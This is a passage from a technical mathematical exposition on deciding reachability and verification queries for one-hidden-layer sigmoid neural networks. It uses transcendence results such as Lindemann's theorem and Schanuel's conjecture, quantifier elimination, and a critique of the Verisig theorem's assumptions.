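In general, the procedure replaces s by a variable and eliminates t, which leaves a combination of sign conditions on polynomials in s with integer coefficients. As in the zero test at a rational input, s is transcendental, so such a polynomial vanishes at s only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, finitely many digits determine its sign. The number of digits needed depends on how close to zero such a polynomial can come at s. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti use the term "root barrier" for a lower bound on the polynomial's absolute value at s in terms of its degree and the size of its coefficients.

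Endpoints need no separate treatment. With t = e^x, σ(2x) − σ(x) reaches 1/10 for some x between 0 and 2/5 exactly when t³ − 9t² + 11t + 1 ≤ 0 for some t between 1 and e^(2/5). This polynomial is positive at t = 1 and decreases over the interval, so only its sign at the right end matters. With s = e^(1/5), its value there is s⁶ − 9s⁴ + 11s² + 1 ≈ 0.70, so σ(2x) − σ(x) stays below 1/10.

The theorem in *Verisig* avoids these constants by assuming that e^b is rational for every bias b, and that e^(α/d) is rational for every interval endpoint α, where d is the product of the weights' denominators. Zero is the only rational number whose exponential is rational, so if all the data are rational, the theorem covers only networks without biases on the single-point interval [0, 0].

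Ivanov and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are always parameters that satisfy it arbitrarily close to the given ones. For example, one could replace a bias of 1/2 with ln 1.6487 ≈ 0.499987. The exact answer would then be for a slightly different network, and near a threshold the two networks can have different answers. Treating s as a transcendental constant makes the replacement unnecessary. Their paper does not do this, although doing so requires only Lindemann's theorem and quantifier elimination.

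*Univariate real root isolation in presence of logarithms* presents a closely related method from computer algebra. It isolates the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients contain log α for a positive algebraic number α. Its algorithms approximate the coefficients and solve the approximate polynomial, using worst-case bounds on the distance between roots to determine how accurate the approximation must be. Both methods handle coefficients that contain a single transcendental constant, which is a logarithm in that paper and an exponential here.

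### How often the output can equal a threshold

The number of neurons limits how often f can take the same value. Multiply the equation f(x) = θ by all N denominators 1 + e^(wᵢx + bᵢ) and expand. The result is a sum with one term for each subset I of the neurons:

(c − θ + the sum of aᵢ over I) · e^(the sum of wᵢx + bᵢ over I).

The first factor is the output the network would have if the neurons in I were at 1 and all others at 0, minus θ.

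There are 2^N subsets, so the equation contains at most 2^N different exponentials. A sum of k exponentials with different rates and nonzero coefficients has at most k − 1 real roots. For k = 1, the sum is a single exponential, which has no real roots. For larger k, divide the sum by one of its exponentials, which leaves the roots unchanged and turns that term into a constant. The derivative then has only k − 1 terms and, by induction, at most k − 2 roots. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a function has a root between any two neighbouring roots of the function, so the function has at most one more root than its derivative. So f(x) = θ has at most 2^N − 1 real solutions, unless f is constantly θ. This bound also holds for irrational weights and biases.

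Two neurons can reach the limit of three. The network

f(x) = 1 − 11σ(x) + 9σ(2x)

is zero where (t − 1)(t² − 9t + 1) = 0 with t = eˣ, that is, at x = 0 and x ≈ ±2.185.

In many cases the signs of the coefficients give a better bound. As in Descartes' rule of signs for polynomials, the number of roots is at most the number of sign changes in the coefficients when they are ordered by rate. For σ(2x) − σ(x) = 1/10, clearing denominators and setting t = eˣ gives a polynomial whose coefficients of 1, t, t² and t³ are −1/10, −11/10, 9/10 and −1/10. These change sign twice, so the two solutions near 0.448 and 2.017 are the only ones. Equal weights also lower the bound. If all N neurons have the same nonzero weight w, the only rates are 0, w, 2w, …, Nw, so there are at most N solutions.

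The inputs for which f(x) ≥ θ therefore form at most 2^(N−1) separate intervals, some of which may be single points. The maximum is two intervals for two neurons and 512 for ten.

Checking whether f equals θ everywhere is also a zero test. Collecting the terms with the same rate in the expanded equation gives coefficients that are polynomials in s, and f is constantly θ exactly if all of them are zero. For σ(x) + σ(−x) and θ = 1, for instance, the terms for the empty subset and for both neurons together are −1 and +1, which cancel, and the other two are zero. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (2025) uses the transcendence of e in a randomised test of whether an exponential polynomial is zero everywhere. The test evaluates the expression at a random rational point. With high probability, exponents that differ as polynomials also differ in value at that point, and a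 sum that is not identically zero is then nonzero there.

### Joint conditions and the shift that removes biases

If a condition contains both x and f(x), the substitution t = e^(x/D) no longer removes x. If the network has no biases, the one-variable procedure still applies, with u = x/D as its variable.

Double roots at zero, the only ones that can remain once repeated factors are gone, do occur in networks. Consider f(x) = 4σ(x) − 2 and the query whether f(x) ≥ x for some x > 0. Multiplying out gives

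(2 − x)eˣ − (2 + x) ≥ 0.

At x = 0 the left side and its first two derivatives are zero, so the curve of f stays very close to the line y = x near that point. At x = 0.01 it is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ below the line. A numerical search would have to examine smaller and smaller intervals near 0. The exact procedure calculates the derivatives at 0, which are integers. The third is −1, so the left side is negative just to the right of 0. Its second derivative, −x·eˣ, is negative for all x > 0, so the left side stays negative and the answer is no.

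The same use of Rolle's theorem also bounds the number of solutions of f(x) = x. In the expanded equation, the coefficients of the exponentials are linear in x, so there are at most 2^(N+1) − 1 solutions, counted with multiplicity. For one neuron the bound is three, and 4σ(x) − 2 = x reaches it with a triple root at 0.

Biases sometimes disappear after a shift. Substituting x = z + h changes the bias of each neuron from bᵢ to bᵢ + wᵢh, so a rational shift h removes all of them exactly if −bᵢ/wᵢ has the same value h for every neuron. This is again the requirement that all the neurons pass through 1/2 at the same input. The network σ(2x − 2) − σ(x − 1) meets it with h = 1. In terms of z = x − 1, the condition f(x) ≥ x becomes

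σ(2z) − σ(z) ≥ z + 1,

which has integer coefficients after multiplying out. A single neuron with a nonzero weight always permits such a shift. Two neurons chosen at random almost never do, and any other rational shift leaves at least one neuron with a nonzero rational bias and hence a transcendental coefficient.

### Touching points when no shift works

The network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(x + 1) is about the simplest one whose biases no shift removes. Let m be rational, and ask whether

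f(x) ≥ x/4 + m for some x ≥ 0.

On this half-line, f(x) − x/4 rises to a single maximum and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the maximum lies at the point ξ > 0 with

e^(ξ + 1/2) + e^(−ξ − 1/2) = √e + 1/√e + 4.

This gives ξ ≈ 1.3068 and a maximum of M ≈ 1.3697158. The answer to the query is yes for m = 1.3697 and no for m = 1.3698. For every rational m different from M, computing enough digits of M settles the question. If M were rational, however, the line would exactly touch the curve when m = M, and no number of digits could confirm it.

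M is very unlikely to be rational, but the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem does not exclude it. Say that a number depends algebraically on e if the two satisfy a nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The equation for ξ shows that e^ξ depends algebraically on e, and so does the output f(ξ), because it is a fraction built from e^ξ and e. If M were rational, ξ = 4(f(ξ) − M) would also depend algebraically on e, as e^ξ does.

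This ξ is transcendental because no algebraic number satisfies the equation above, so the theorem does not give the contradiction it would give for an algebraic ξ. Schanuel's conjecture does cover this case. Since ξ is irrational, 1 and ξ are linearly independent over the rationals, so the conjecture requires two of the numbers 1, ξ, e and e^ξ to be algebraically independent. That is impossible if ξ and e^ξ both depend algebraically on e.

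Other joint conditions lead to the same problem. Multiplying out gives polynomials in x, t and s. If a double root ξ remains after repeated factors are removed, both ξ and e^ξ depend algebraically on e. Whether such a root can be ruled out depends on what kind of number ξ is.

At a rational ξ, all the exponentials are powers of a single root of e, so the zero test for rational inputs applies. The network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(x − 2) has a contact at a rational point. On the half-line x ≥ 1, it satisfies f(x) ≥ x only at x = 1, where σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1. A program that tests rational candidates one after another while computing more digits will eventually find a contact of this kind.

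Irrational algebraic numbers cause no difficulty. At such a ξ, s and t are algebraically independent by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, so a polynomial in x, t and s can vanish there only if it has a factor in x alone, whose roots ordinary algebra can find. In *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials*, Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2023) similarly observe that a nonzero algebraic root of an exponential polynomial with algebraic coefficients must be a root of every polynomial that multiplies an exponential.

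The only remaining touching points are transcendental, and ruling them out requires Schanuel's conjecture. A program that tests rational candidates and refines numerically is correct whenever it stops. It can fail to stop only if a function touches zero, or two different functions are both zero, at a transcendental point. This does not affect queries with a clear margin, such as the one above with m = 1.3.

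### What published root-finding methods cover

Touching points also make the problem hard for Chonev and colleagues. They study solutions of linear differential equations with algebraic coefficients and initial values, which are exponential polynomials with algebraic and possibly complex exponents. If all real roots are simple and the other roots come in conjugate pairs, a numerical method suffices on a bounded interval. It covers the interval with small discs in the complex plane and counts the roots in each disc with a contour integral. The integral yields a whole number, so a close enough approximation determines it exactly. A disc centred on the real line contains non-real roots only in pairs, so an odd count proves that it contains a real root.

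A double real root would also contribute an even number. Chonev and colleagues therefore factor the function first and use Schanuel's conjecture to show that each factor has only simple real roots. They report that without the conjecture, decidability is open even on bounded intervals. Their functions have algebraic coefficients, which excludes a network with unrelated biases and a joint condition.

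In *Zeros of E-functions and of exponential polynomials defined over Q̄*, Fischler and Rivoal (2025) study exponential polynomials in one variable with algebraic coefficients and exponents. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, they show that if two of these share a root other than 0, they have a common factor that vanishes there. When all the exponents are rational multiples of one number, as in a network without biases, the proof requires only Lindemann's theorem.

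The statement is false for other coefficients. Fischler and Rivoal give the counterexample of eˣ − e and e^(√2·x) − e^√2, which both vanish at x = 1 but have no common factor that vanishes there. Biases bring e into a network's coefficients, so a network with biases falls under this less favourable case.

*Real root isolation for exp–log–arctan functions* (Strzeboński, 2012) gives a method that applies much more widely. It isolates the real roots of functions built from exp, log, arctan and constants by addition, multiplication and composition. This class also includes division, because 1/x = x·exp(−log(x²)). It therefore contains every network f in this section, with any biases, as well as f(x) − θ and f(x) − x.

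The guarantee for this broader method depends on Schanuel's conjecture. To recognise a touching point, a program must test whether a number built from exponentials and logarithms is zero, and the general test that Karimov and colleagues describe is certain to stop only if the conjecture holds. For separate conditions, the argument with the transcendental constant s adds a guarantee that this general approach lacks. Strzeboński discusses an implementation and presents empirical results, so a user with a one-input network has a practical method to start from.

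The divide between one and several independent quantities also appears in *Positive root isolation for poly-powers*, which treats polynomials with real algebraic exponents, such as x^√2 − 3x + 1. The paper classifies these functions as simple or non-simple by the number of linearly independent exponents. For simple functions, the method is complete by the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, which states that a^b is transcendental if a and b are algebraic, a is neither 0 nor 1, and b is irrational. For non-simple functions, completeness depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

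The Sturm sequences of Barbagallo and colleagues seem at first to avoid the problem, because they count roots without evaluating anything at a turning point. Their method and its 2019 sequel apply to functions F(x, φ(x)), where φ′ = Φ(x, φ) and both F and Φ are polynomials with integer coefficients. The sigmoid qualifies because σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a general φ, *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* assumes an oracle, a subroutine that supplies the sign of a function at any algebraic number. Such a subroutine exists for the sigmoid because, by Lindemann's theorem, σ(α) is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic α.

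Even one biased neuron fits without a shift. The function φ(x) = σ(x + 1) satisfies the same differential equation as σ(x), and the bias appears nowhere in it. Two neurons with unrelated biases do not fit, because expressing one through the other gives

σ(x + 1) = eσ(x)/(1 + (e − 1)σ(x)),

and the coefficients are no longer integers.

If the coefficients contain e, the points where the algorithm divides the line and determines signs are no longer always algebraic, and x = e can be one of them. The algorithm would then need the sign of a polynomial in e and eᵉ, and without Schanuel's conjecture there is no proof that such a polynomial is nonzero.

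## One hidden layer with several inputs

With a second input, the exponents contain two independent variables, so the procedure of Achatz and colleagues does not accept even σ(x₁) + σ(x₂). Isolating roots one by one also fails, because the solutions of an equation in two inputs usually form curves. For example, σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) = 1 holds everywhere on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.

Queries with separate conditions are still decidable without any conjecture, for any number of inputs. Each pair of positive numbers equals (e^(x₁), e^(x₂)) for exactly one pair of real numbers x₁ and x₂. If the inputs occur only inside exponentials, two positive variables can therefore replace e^(x₁) and e^(x₂), which turns the query into a statement of real arithmetic.

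### Three neurons without biases

Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂)

and the claim that its output is always less than 1. Bounding each neuron separately gives only −1 < f < 2. With u = e^(x₁) and v = e^(x₂), the exponential in the third neuron is uv, so

f = u/(1 + u) + v/(1 + v) − uv/(1 + uv).

Subtracting this from 1 and combining the fractions for the first two neurons gives

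1 − f = (1 − uv)/((1 + u)(1 + v)) + uv/(1 + uv).

The common denominator (1 + u)(1 + v)(1 + uv) is positive, and over it the numerator is

(1 − uv)(1 + uv) + uv(1 + u)(1 + v) = 1 + uv + uv(u + v).

Every term on the right is positive, so f < 1 for all real inputs. The numerator of f, u + v + uv + u²v², also has only positive terms, so f > 0.

The bound of 1 is the best possible because the output tends to 1 as both inputs grow. At x₁ = x₂ = 10, the output is about 0.99991. Sampling would produce values ever closer to 1 but would not prove that the output never reaches 1.

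### The theorem in Verisig

The theorem on one-hidden-layer networks in *Verisig* rests on this substitution. Ivanov and colleagues confine each input xⱼ to an interval from αⱼ to βⱼ and allow any formula of real arithmetic as the condition on the outputs. They credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Lafferriere, Pappas and Yovine on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The proof has four steps:

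1. Let d₀ be the product of the denominators of all the weights in the hidden layer. Dividing every input by d₀ turns the weights wᵢⱼ into integers rᵢⱼ = d₀wᵢⱼ and the interval endpoints into αⱼ/d₀ and βⱼ/d₀.
2. Set zⱼ = e^(−xⱼ/d₀). Neuron i then equals 1/(1 + e^(−bᵢ) · z₁^(rᵢ₁) · z₂^(rᵢ₂) ⋯), with one factor for each input. Since the exponential is monotone, the interval for xⱼ becomes an interval for zⱼ, from e^(−βⱼ/d₀) to e^(−αⱼ/d₀).
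3. Where an exponent rᵢⱼ is negative, introduce a second variable z′ⱼ with zⱼz′ⱼ = 1 and write a positive power of z′ⱼ instead.
4. Multiply each neuron's equation by its denominator, which is positive. This leaves polynomial equations and inequalities.

The minus sign in zⱼ comes from writing the sigmoid as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and zⱼ = e^(xⱼ/d₀) would work equally well. The least common denominator D of the weights can replace d₀ and often keeps the exponents smaller. For the weights 1/2 and 1/4, d₀ is 8 but D is 4.

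After these steps, the formula still contains the constants e^(bᵢ), e^(αⱼ/d₀) and e^(βⱼ/d₀). The theorem assumes that they are all rational. As in the one-input case, this excludes every nonzero rational bias and endpoint. Even the bias-free network σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) on the unit square violates the assumption, because u ranges from 1 to e.

The assumption allows biases such as ln 2 and, for networks with integer weights, endpoints such as ln 3. Ivanov and colleagues' 2018 preprint required only the weights to be rational, so networks with these biases qualified. The version published in 2019 requires all of the network's parameters to be rational and its biases to be logarithms of rational numbers, so every bias must be zero.

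The abstract states without qualification that reachability is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, and the preprint's conclusion repeats the claim. The theorem proves much less, but the claim is correct for rational data, as the next derivation shows.

A small change to the biases, made to satisfy the assumption, does not affect the answer if the margin is large enough. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so changing every bias by at most δ changes the output c + Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) by at most δ/4 times the sum of the |aᵢ|. If the altered network's output stays below a threshold by more than this amount, the original network's output does too.

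Ivanov and colleagues argue that the restriction to one hidden layer is not severe because such networks are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. This helps a designer who is free to choose the network. However, a result about a shallow substitute applies to an existing deep network only with a proved bound on the difference between the two.

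### Removing the restriction

The result for sigmoid networks with arbitrary rational biases and input limits appears to be unpublished, so the full derivation follows. It extends the one-input argument with s = e^(1/B) to any number of inputs and replaces the intervals with general linear inequalities.

The network has inputs x₁, …, xₙ, one hidden layer, rational parameters and outputs yₖ = cₖ + Σ aₖᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). The query may combine rational linear inequalities in the inputs with "and", "or" and "not", and may put any condition of real arithmetic on the outputs.

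1. Let D be a common denominator of the hidden weights and set zⱼ = e^(xⱼ/D). Then e^(wᵢ·x) is a product of integer powers of z₁, …, zₙ.
2. Scale each input inequality so that the coefficients on the left are integers: m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ ≤ d. Dividing by D and applying the exponential, which is increasing, gives the equivalent inequality z₁^(m₁) ⋯ zₙ^(mₙ) ≤ e^(d/D).
3. Let B be a common denominator of all the biases and all the numbers d/D, and let s = e^(1/B). Every constant left over from the biases and input limits is now an integer power of s.
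4. Multiply out the denominators and the negative powers, all of which are positive. The result is a formula Φ(s) of real arithmetic that begins "there are positive z₁, …, zₙ such that" and has s as its only free variable. The correspondence between x and z is one-to-one, so the answer to the query is yes exactly if Φ(s) is true at s = e^(1/B).
5. Treat s as an unknown positive number and eliminate all the quantifiers. This leaves a combination of conditions P(s) > 0 and P(s) = 0, where each P is a polynomial with integer coefficients. The combination is equivalent to Φ(s) for every positive s.
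6. Determine the sign of each P at e^(1/B) as in the one-input case. This always works because e^(1/B) is transcendental.

The last two steps have a geometric meaning. The roots of the polynomials P divide the positive half-line into finitely many intervals, and the truth of Φ(s) can change only at these roots. The roots are algebraic and e^(1/B) is transcendental, so e^(1/B) always lies strictly inside one of the intervals.

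The following table gives some translations for two inputs with D = 1 and B = 2, so that u = e^(x₁), v = e^(x₂) and s = √e.

| In terms of the inputs | In terms of u, v and s |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | u ≤ s² |
| 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1/2 | u² ≤ sv³ |
| −1/2 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1/2 | v ≤ su and u ≤ sv |
| σ(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) | s²u/(v² + s²u) |

For example, can the three-neuron network f reach 3/5 in the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2? Here s = e, and the triangle becomes u ≥ 1, v ≥ 1, uv ≤ s². For a fixed product uv ≥ 1, f is largest when u = v. Along u = v it rises with u, so the largest value occurs at u = v = s. The query is therefore equivalent to

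2s/(1 + s) − s²/(1 + s²) ≥ 3/5,

which multiplies out to

(s − 3)(2s² − 2s + 1) ≥ 0.

The quadratic factor is always positive, so the question about the network reduces to whether e is at least 3, which it is not. The left side of the first inequality is also the exact maximum of f on the triangle, which is about 0.5813 at s = e.

The derivation also works when some of the quantifiers are "for all". For example, a designer might ask whether for every sensor reading x₁ there is a setting x₂ that makes f equal to 1/2. In the new variables, the question is whether for every u > 0 there is a v > 0 that makes f equal to 1/2, and v = 1/u always works.

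### A bias at the edge

Adding a bias to the third neuron shows the procedure at work on a borderline case. Let

g(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂ + b),

and write k for e^b. The numerator of 1 − g is now

1 + (2k − 1)uv + kuv(u + v),

and g reaches 1 exactly if this expression is zero or negative for some positive u and v. If the product uv has a fixed value r², the sum u + v is smallest when u = v = r. So the condition becomes

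2kr³ − (1 − 2k)r² + 1 ≤ 0 for some r > 0.

When k ≥ 1/2, the left side is always positive. When k < 1/2, it is smallest at r = (1 − 2k)/(3k), where it equals 1 − (1 − 2k)³/(27k²). Requiring this minimum to be at most zero gives

(8k − 1)(k + 1)² ≤ 0.

So g reaches 1 if and only if e^b ≤ 1/8 = 0.125. It does not reach 1 for b = −2, since e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. It does for b = −2.1, since e^(−2.1) ≈ 0.122, and the output at x₁ = x₂ = 0.7 is about 1.0046. No rational b gives e^b = 1/8.

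The bias that gives equality is −ln 8 ≈ −2.07944, for which g touches 1 at x₁ = x₂ = ln 2. This bias satisfies the assumption in *Verisig*. Suppose a stored network has the bias −2.0794 and a user changes it to −ln 8 to make the theorem applicable. The bias changes by about 0.00004, but the answer changes from no to yes, which is wrong for the stored network.

There is always some small alteration that preserves the answer. Because e^(1/B) lies strictly between neighbouring cut points, any rational number q in the same gap can replace it. This amounts to multiplying all the biases and all the input limits by the same factor, B·ln q. Altering them independently is riskier. The network

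σ(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + σ(x₂ − x₁ − 1)

has output 1 for every input, and it still does if both biases change by a common factor. If ln 2.718 replaces the bias 1 and −ln 2.719 replaces the bias −1, the output is never 1. Finding out how wide the gap is requires the quantifier elimination anyway, after which the exact constant causes no further difficulty.

### Related results with a fixed constant

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti carry out the elimination and sign steps in a more general setting. Their formulas add to real arithmetic a fixed number ξ and a test for whether a variable is an integer power of ξ. The algorithm treats ξ as an additional free variable during quantifier elimination, then evaluates the signs of the resulting polynomials at ξ. They describe it as a standard fact that this last step is solvable when ξ is transcendental and a program can approximate it.

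If the condition on the outputs has no quantifiers, Φ(e^(1/B)) is one of the formulas covered by Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti's theorem, with ξ = e^(1/B) and no use of the integer-power test. The theorem therefore implies that Φ(e^(1/B)) is decidable, and a sigmoid network needs only the additional substitution that removes the inputs from the exponents. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti list neural network verification among the fields that have used Macintyre and Wilkie's conditional theorem as a black box, and they ask which of these problems can be solved without relying on an unproved conjecture.

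Their example of such a problem is a game with chance moves in which the players weigh payoffs by entropic risk, a risk-averse measure. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) showed how to decide whether a player can achieve a given risk threshold, but for powers of e the proof needed Schanuel's conjecture, even when all other data were rational. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti proved that the problem is decidable without assuming the conjecture.

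De Moura and Passmore's *Computation in Real Closed Infinitesimal and Transcendental Extensions of the Rationals* presents a software library for computing with such constants. The library stores a number built from e as a ratio of two polynomials in a symbol for e. It finds the sign of a nonzero number as in step 6 of the derivation, by narrowing an interval around it until the interval excludes zero.

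The user must guarantee that each new constant is transcendental over the field built so far, or the sign computation may run forever. In De Moura and Passmore's example, π and √π are each transcendental, but √π is a root of x² − π. Biases of 1 and 1/2 would cause the same problem if a user entered e and √e as unrelated constants. Expressing both as powers of s = √e avoids this.

The procedure can handle several constants if they are algebraically independent, so it allows irrational algebraic biases. With biases 1 and √2, for example, it treats e and e^√2 as two free variables, because they are algebraically independent by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. A rational bias can also have the logarithm of a positive rational number added to it, as in 1 + ln 2, which contributes the factor 2e.

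### Comparing two inputs or two networks

Many specifications involve two evaluations of the same network. When several inputs are allowed, two evaluations of a one-hidden-layer network can count as one larger network with two sets of inputs and still a single hidden layer. A linear relation between the two sets, such as a limit on how far apart they are, is then an ordinary input condition.

This settles a type of question about a single neuron that the one-variable procedure could not accept. Can two inputs less than 1/10 apart give sigmoid outputs that differ by more than θ, where θ is between 0 and 1? Take the outputs σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), and let s = e^(1/10). The input condition becomes u < sv and v < su. If v is the larger of the two, the difference between the outputs is

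(v − u)/((1 + u)(1 + v)),

which increases with v and so approaches its upper limit as v approaches su. Choosing the best u as well leaves the condition

s > ((1 + θ)/(1 − θ))².

The left side is about 1.10517. For θ = 1/50 the right side is about 1.0833, so the answer is yes. For θ = 1/40 it is 1681/1521 ≈ 1.10519, so the answer is no.

Bollig's lecture notes list seven sample properties of networks, and five of them lead to separate conditions in this way. The first requires the output to stay the same when the inputs are reordered, and the second requires the output to be reordered in the same way as the inputs. The third requires the network to choose the same class for any two inputs in a region that agree on certain features. The fourth requires the same class for inputs that are close together, and the fifth requires two different networks to choose the same class. The procedure decides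 all five for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer if the regions are linear. The other two properties, computing the maximum and sorting the inputs, compare outputs with inputs and therefore need joint conditions.

The notes use the sum of absolute coordinate differences as the distance, which produces linear inequalities. Euclidean distance would not work because the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 becomes (ln u)² + (ln v)² ≤ 1, and real arithmetic has no logarithm. Replacing the disc with a polygon that contains it gives a linear region. A property that holds on the whole polygon also holds on the disc, but a violation found in the polygon may lie outside the disc.

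### What the substitution requires of the network

The hidden weights must be rational, at least after rescaling the inputs. A layer with the neurons σ(x₁) and σ(√2·x₁) contains both e^(x₁) and e^(√2·x₁), and no rescaling can turn these into integer powers of one variable. The output weights can be any algebraic numbers, since they don't appear in an exponent.

The substitution also fails for a second hidden layer, as Ivanov and colleagues note, because it turns e^(σ(x₁)) into e^(u/(1 + u)), which is still an exponential of a variable.

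Joint conditions bring back the inputs themselves, because x₁ equals D·ln z₁ in the new variables. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that verifying any linear specification without quantifiers, including joint ones, reduces to a reachability problem, that is, deciding whether a network's output can reach zero. This reduction does not turn joint conditions into separate ones for the networks considered here. To test "output ≥ first input" by the sign of a single output, a network has to compute the difference between the two, which a layer of sigmoids with a linear output cannot do exactly. If it could, some weighted sum of sigmoids would equal x₁ on an interval. Both functions are analytic, so they would be equal for all real x₁, which is impossible because the sum is bounded.

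## Where several independent exponentials end the unconditional guarantees

The procedure for one hidden layer depends on four features of the query: the inputs occur only inside exponentials, no exponential contains another, the output thresholds are algebraic, and the hidden weights are rational. The substitution then leaves a single transcendental constant, e^(1/B), which Lindemann's theorem is enough to handle. Changing any one feature can introduce a second transcendental number, and the procedure must then determine whether the two are algebraically related. Proved theorems settle this question in only a few of the cases below, though Schanuel's conjecture would settle it in all of them.

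### Inputs that also occur outside the exponentials

A joint condition such as "output ≥ x₁" keeps x₁ in the formula beside e^(x₁). With several inputs this sometimes does no harm. Take the network σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) and a rational number m, and ask whether

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) ≥ x₁/8 + x₂/5 + m for some x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

Here σ(x₁) − x₁/8 and σ(x₂) − x₂/5 have separate maxima. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the maxima lie where this product equals 1/8 and 1/5. That gives x₁ = 2 ln(1 + √2) ≈ 1.763 and x₂ = 2 ln φ ≈ 0.962, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio. The answer is yes for every m up to

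M = (2 + √2)/4 + (5 + √5)/10 − ¼ ln(1 + √2) − ⅖ ln φ ≈ 1.16433.

Alan Baker proved in 1966 that a sum of logarithms of algebraic numbers with algebraic coefficients is either zero or transcendental. So M is transcendental and cannot equal any rational m, which means we can always settle the query by computing finitely many digits of M.

Now add the limit x₁ ≤ 1. The function σ(x₁) − x₁/8 is still rising at 1, so its maximum moves to that endpoint, and M becomes

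M′ = σ(1) − 1/8 + (5 + √5)/10 − ⅖ ln φ ≈ 1.13718.

This number contains both e and ln φ. If it were rational, the two would satisfy a polynomial equation. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem does not exclude that, because ln φ is not algebraic, and Baker's theorem covers only sums of logarithms. Schanuel's conjecture would exclude it, because when applied to 1 and ln φ it requires two of the numbers 1, ln φ, e and φ to be algebraically independent, and these can only be e and ln φ. One ordinary input limit can therefore remove the guarantee, although a program still finds the answer for any m that differs from M′.

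Non-linear input sets cause problems even when the conditions are separate. On the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the output 2σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) reaches its maximum, about 2.0303, at a point (ξ₁, ξ₂) near (0.870, 0.492). Suppose this maximum were a rational number m, and write y₁ for σ(ξ₁), so that σ(ξ₂) = m − 2y₁. At the maximum, the gradient points directly away from the centre. This determines the ratio ξ₂/ξ₁ in terms of y₁, and the equation of the circle then gives ξ₁ and ξ₂. So ξ₁, ξ₂ and their exponentials would all depend algebraically on the single number y₁.

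If ξ₂/ξ₁ is rational, the equation of the circle makes both coordinates algebraic, and the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem rules out a rational maximum. If the ratio is irrational, ruling out a rational maximum depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which implies that at least two of the numbers ξ₁, ξ₂, e^ξ₁ and e^ξ₂ are algebraically independent.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, has the same effect as a joint condition, because the network's output becomes f(x) + x₁ and any threshold on it constrains f(x) and x₁ together.

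### What joint conditions can express

With polynomial joint conditions, the difficulty is as great as it can be for sigmoid networks. A neuron y = σ(x) makes the exponential available through

eˣ = y/(1 − y).

An existential sentence of the real exponential field states that some real numbers satisfy given polynomial conditions on themselves and their exponentials. To turn it into a query, give every exponent its own variable, feed each of these variables into its own neuron with weight 1 and bias 0, and replace the exponentials by the fractions yᵢ/(1 − yᵢ). Multiplying out the denominators, which are positive, leaves polynomial conditions on the inputs and outputs of a single layer. The sentence "there are x and u with u·eˣ + x·eᵘ = 1", which the one-variable procedure cannot accept, becomes

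u·y(1 − v) + x·v(1 − y) = (1 − y)(1 − v), with y = σ(x) and v = σ(u).

An algorithm for these queries would settle Tarski's problem, because Macintyre and Wilkie reduced that problem to testing exponential polynomials for real zeros. According to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023), even a program that stops on every true existential sentence but may run forever on false ones would imply that the full theory is decidable.

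Isac and colleagues reach the same equivalence with linear conditions, for networks that may use four activation functions: sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU. The last of these is ln(max(0, x) + 1). Their definition of a property allows inputs and outputs to occur in the same condition, and their proof uses this freedom. It starts from the identity

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x for 0 < x < 1.

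Suppose a sigmoid neuron with input a and a tanh neuron with input b both output x, while an NLReLU neuron with input x outputs c. Then a − 2b + c = ln x, so linear equations between inputs and outputs define the logarithm for 0 < x < 1. For x > 1, an NLReLU neuron with input x − 1 outputs ln x directly. Logarithms turn products into sums, so linear conditions can express polynomial ones. The proof also needs the bounded exponential e^(1/(1 + x²)), because Macintyre and Wilkie showed that deciding real arithmetic with this function is enough to decide it with the full exponential.

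### Sigmoid neurons alone are enough

Few networks use NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues name a version of the theorem without it as a goal for future work. If joint conditions are allowed, one layer of sigmoid neurons is enough. The derivation builds arithmetic in five steps.

1. **Squares.** For r between 1 and 3, r² is the only number s between 1 and 9 that satisfies

   σ⁻¹((r − 1)/2) + σ⁻¹((r + 1)/4) − 2σ⁻¹(r/3) = σ⁻¹((s − 1)/8) − σ⁻¹(s/9).

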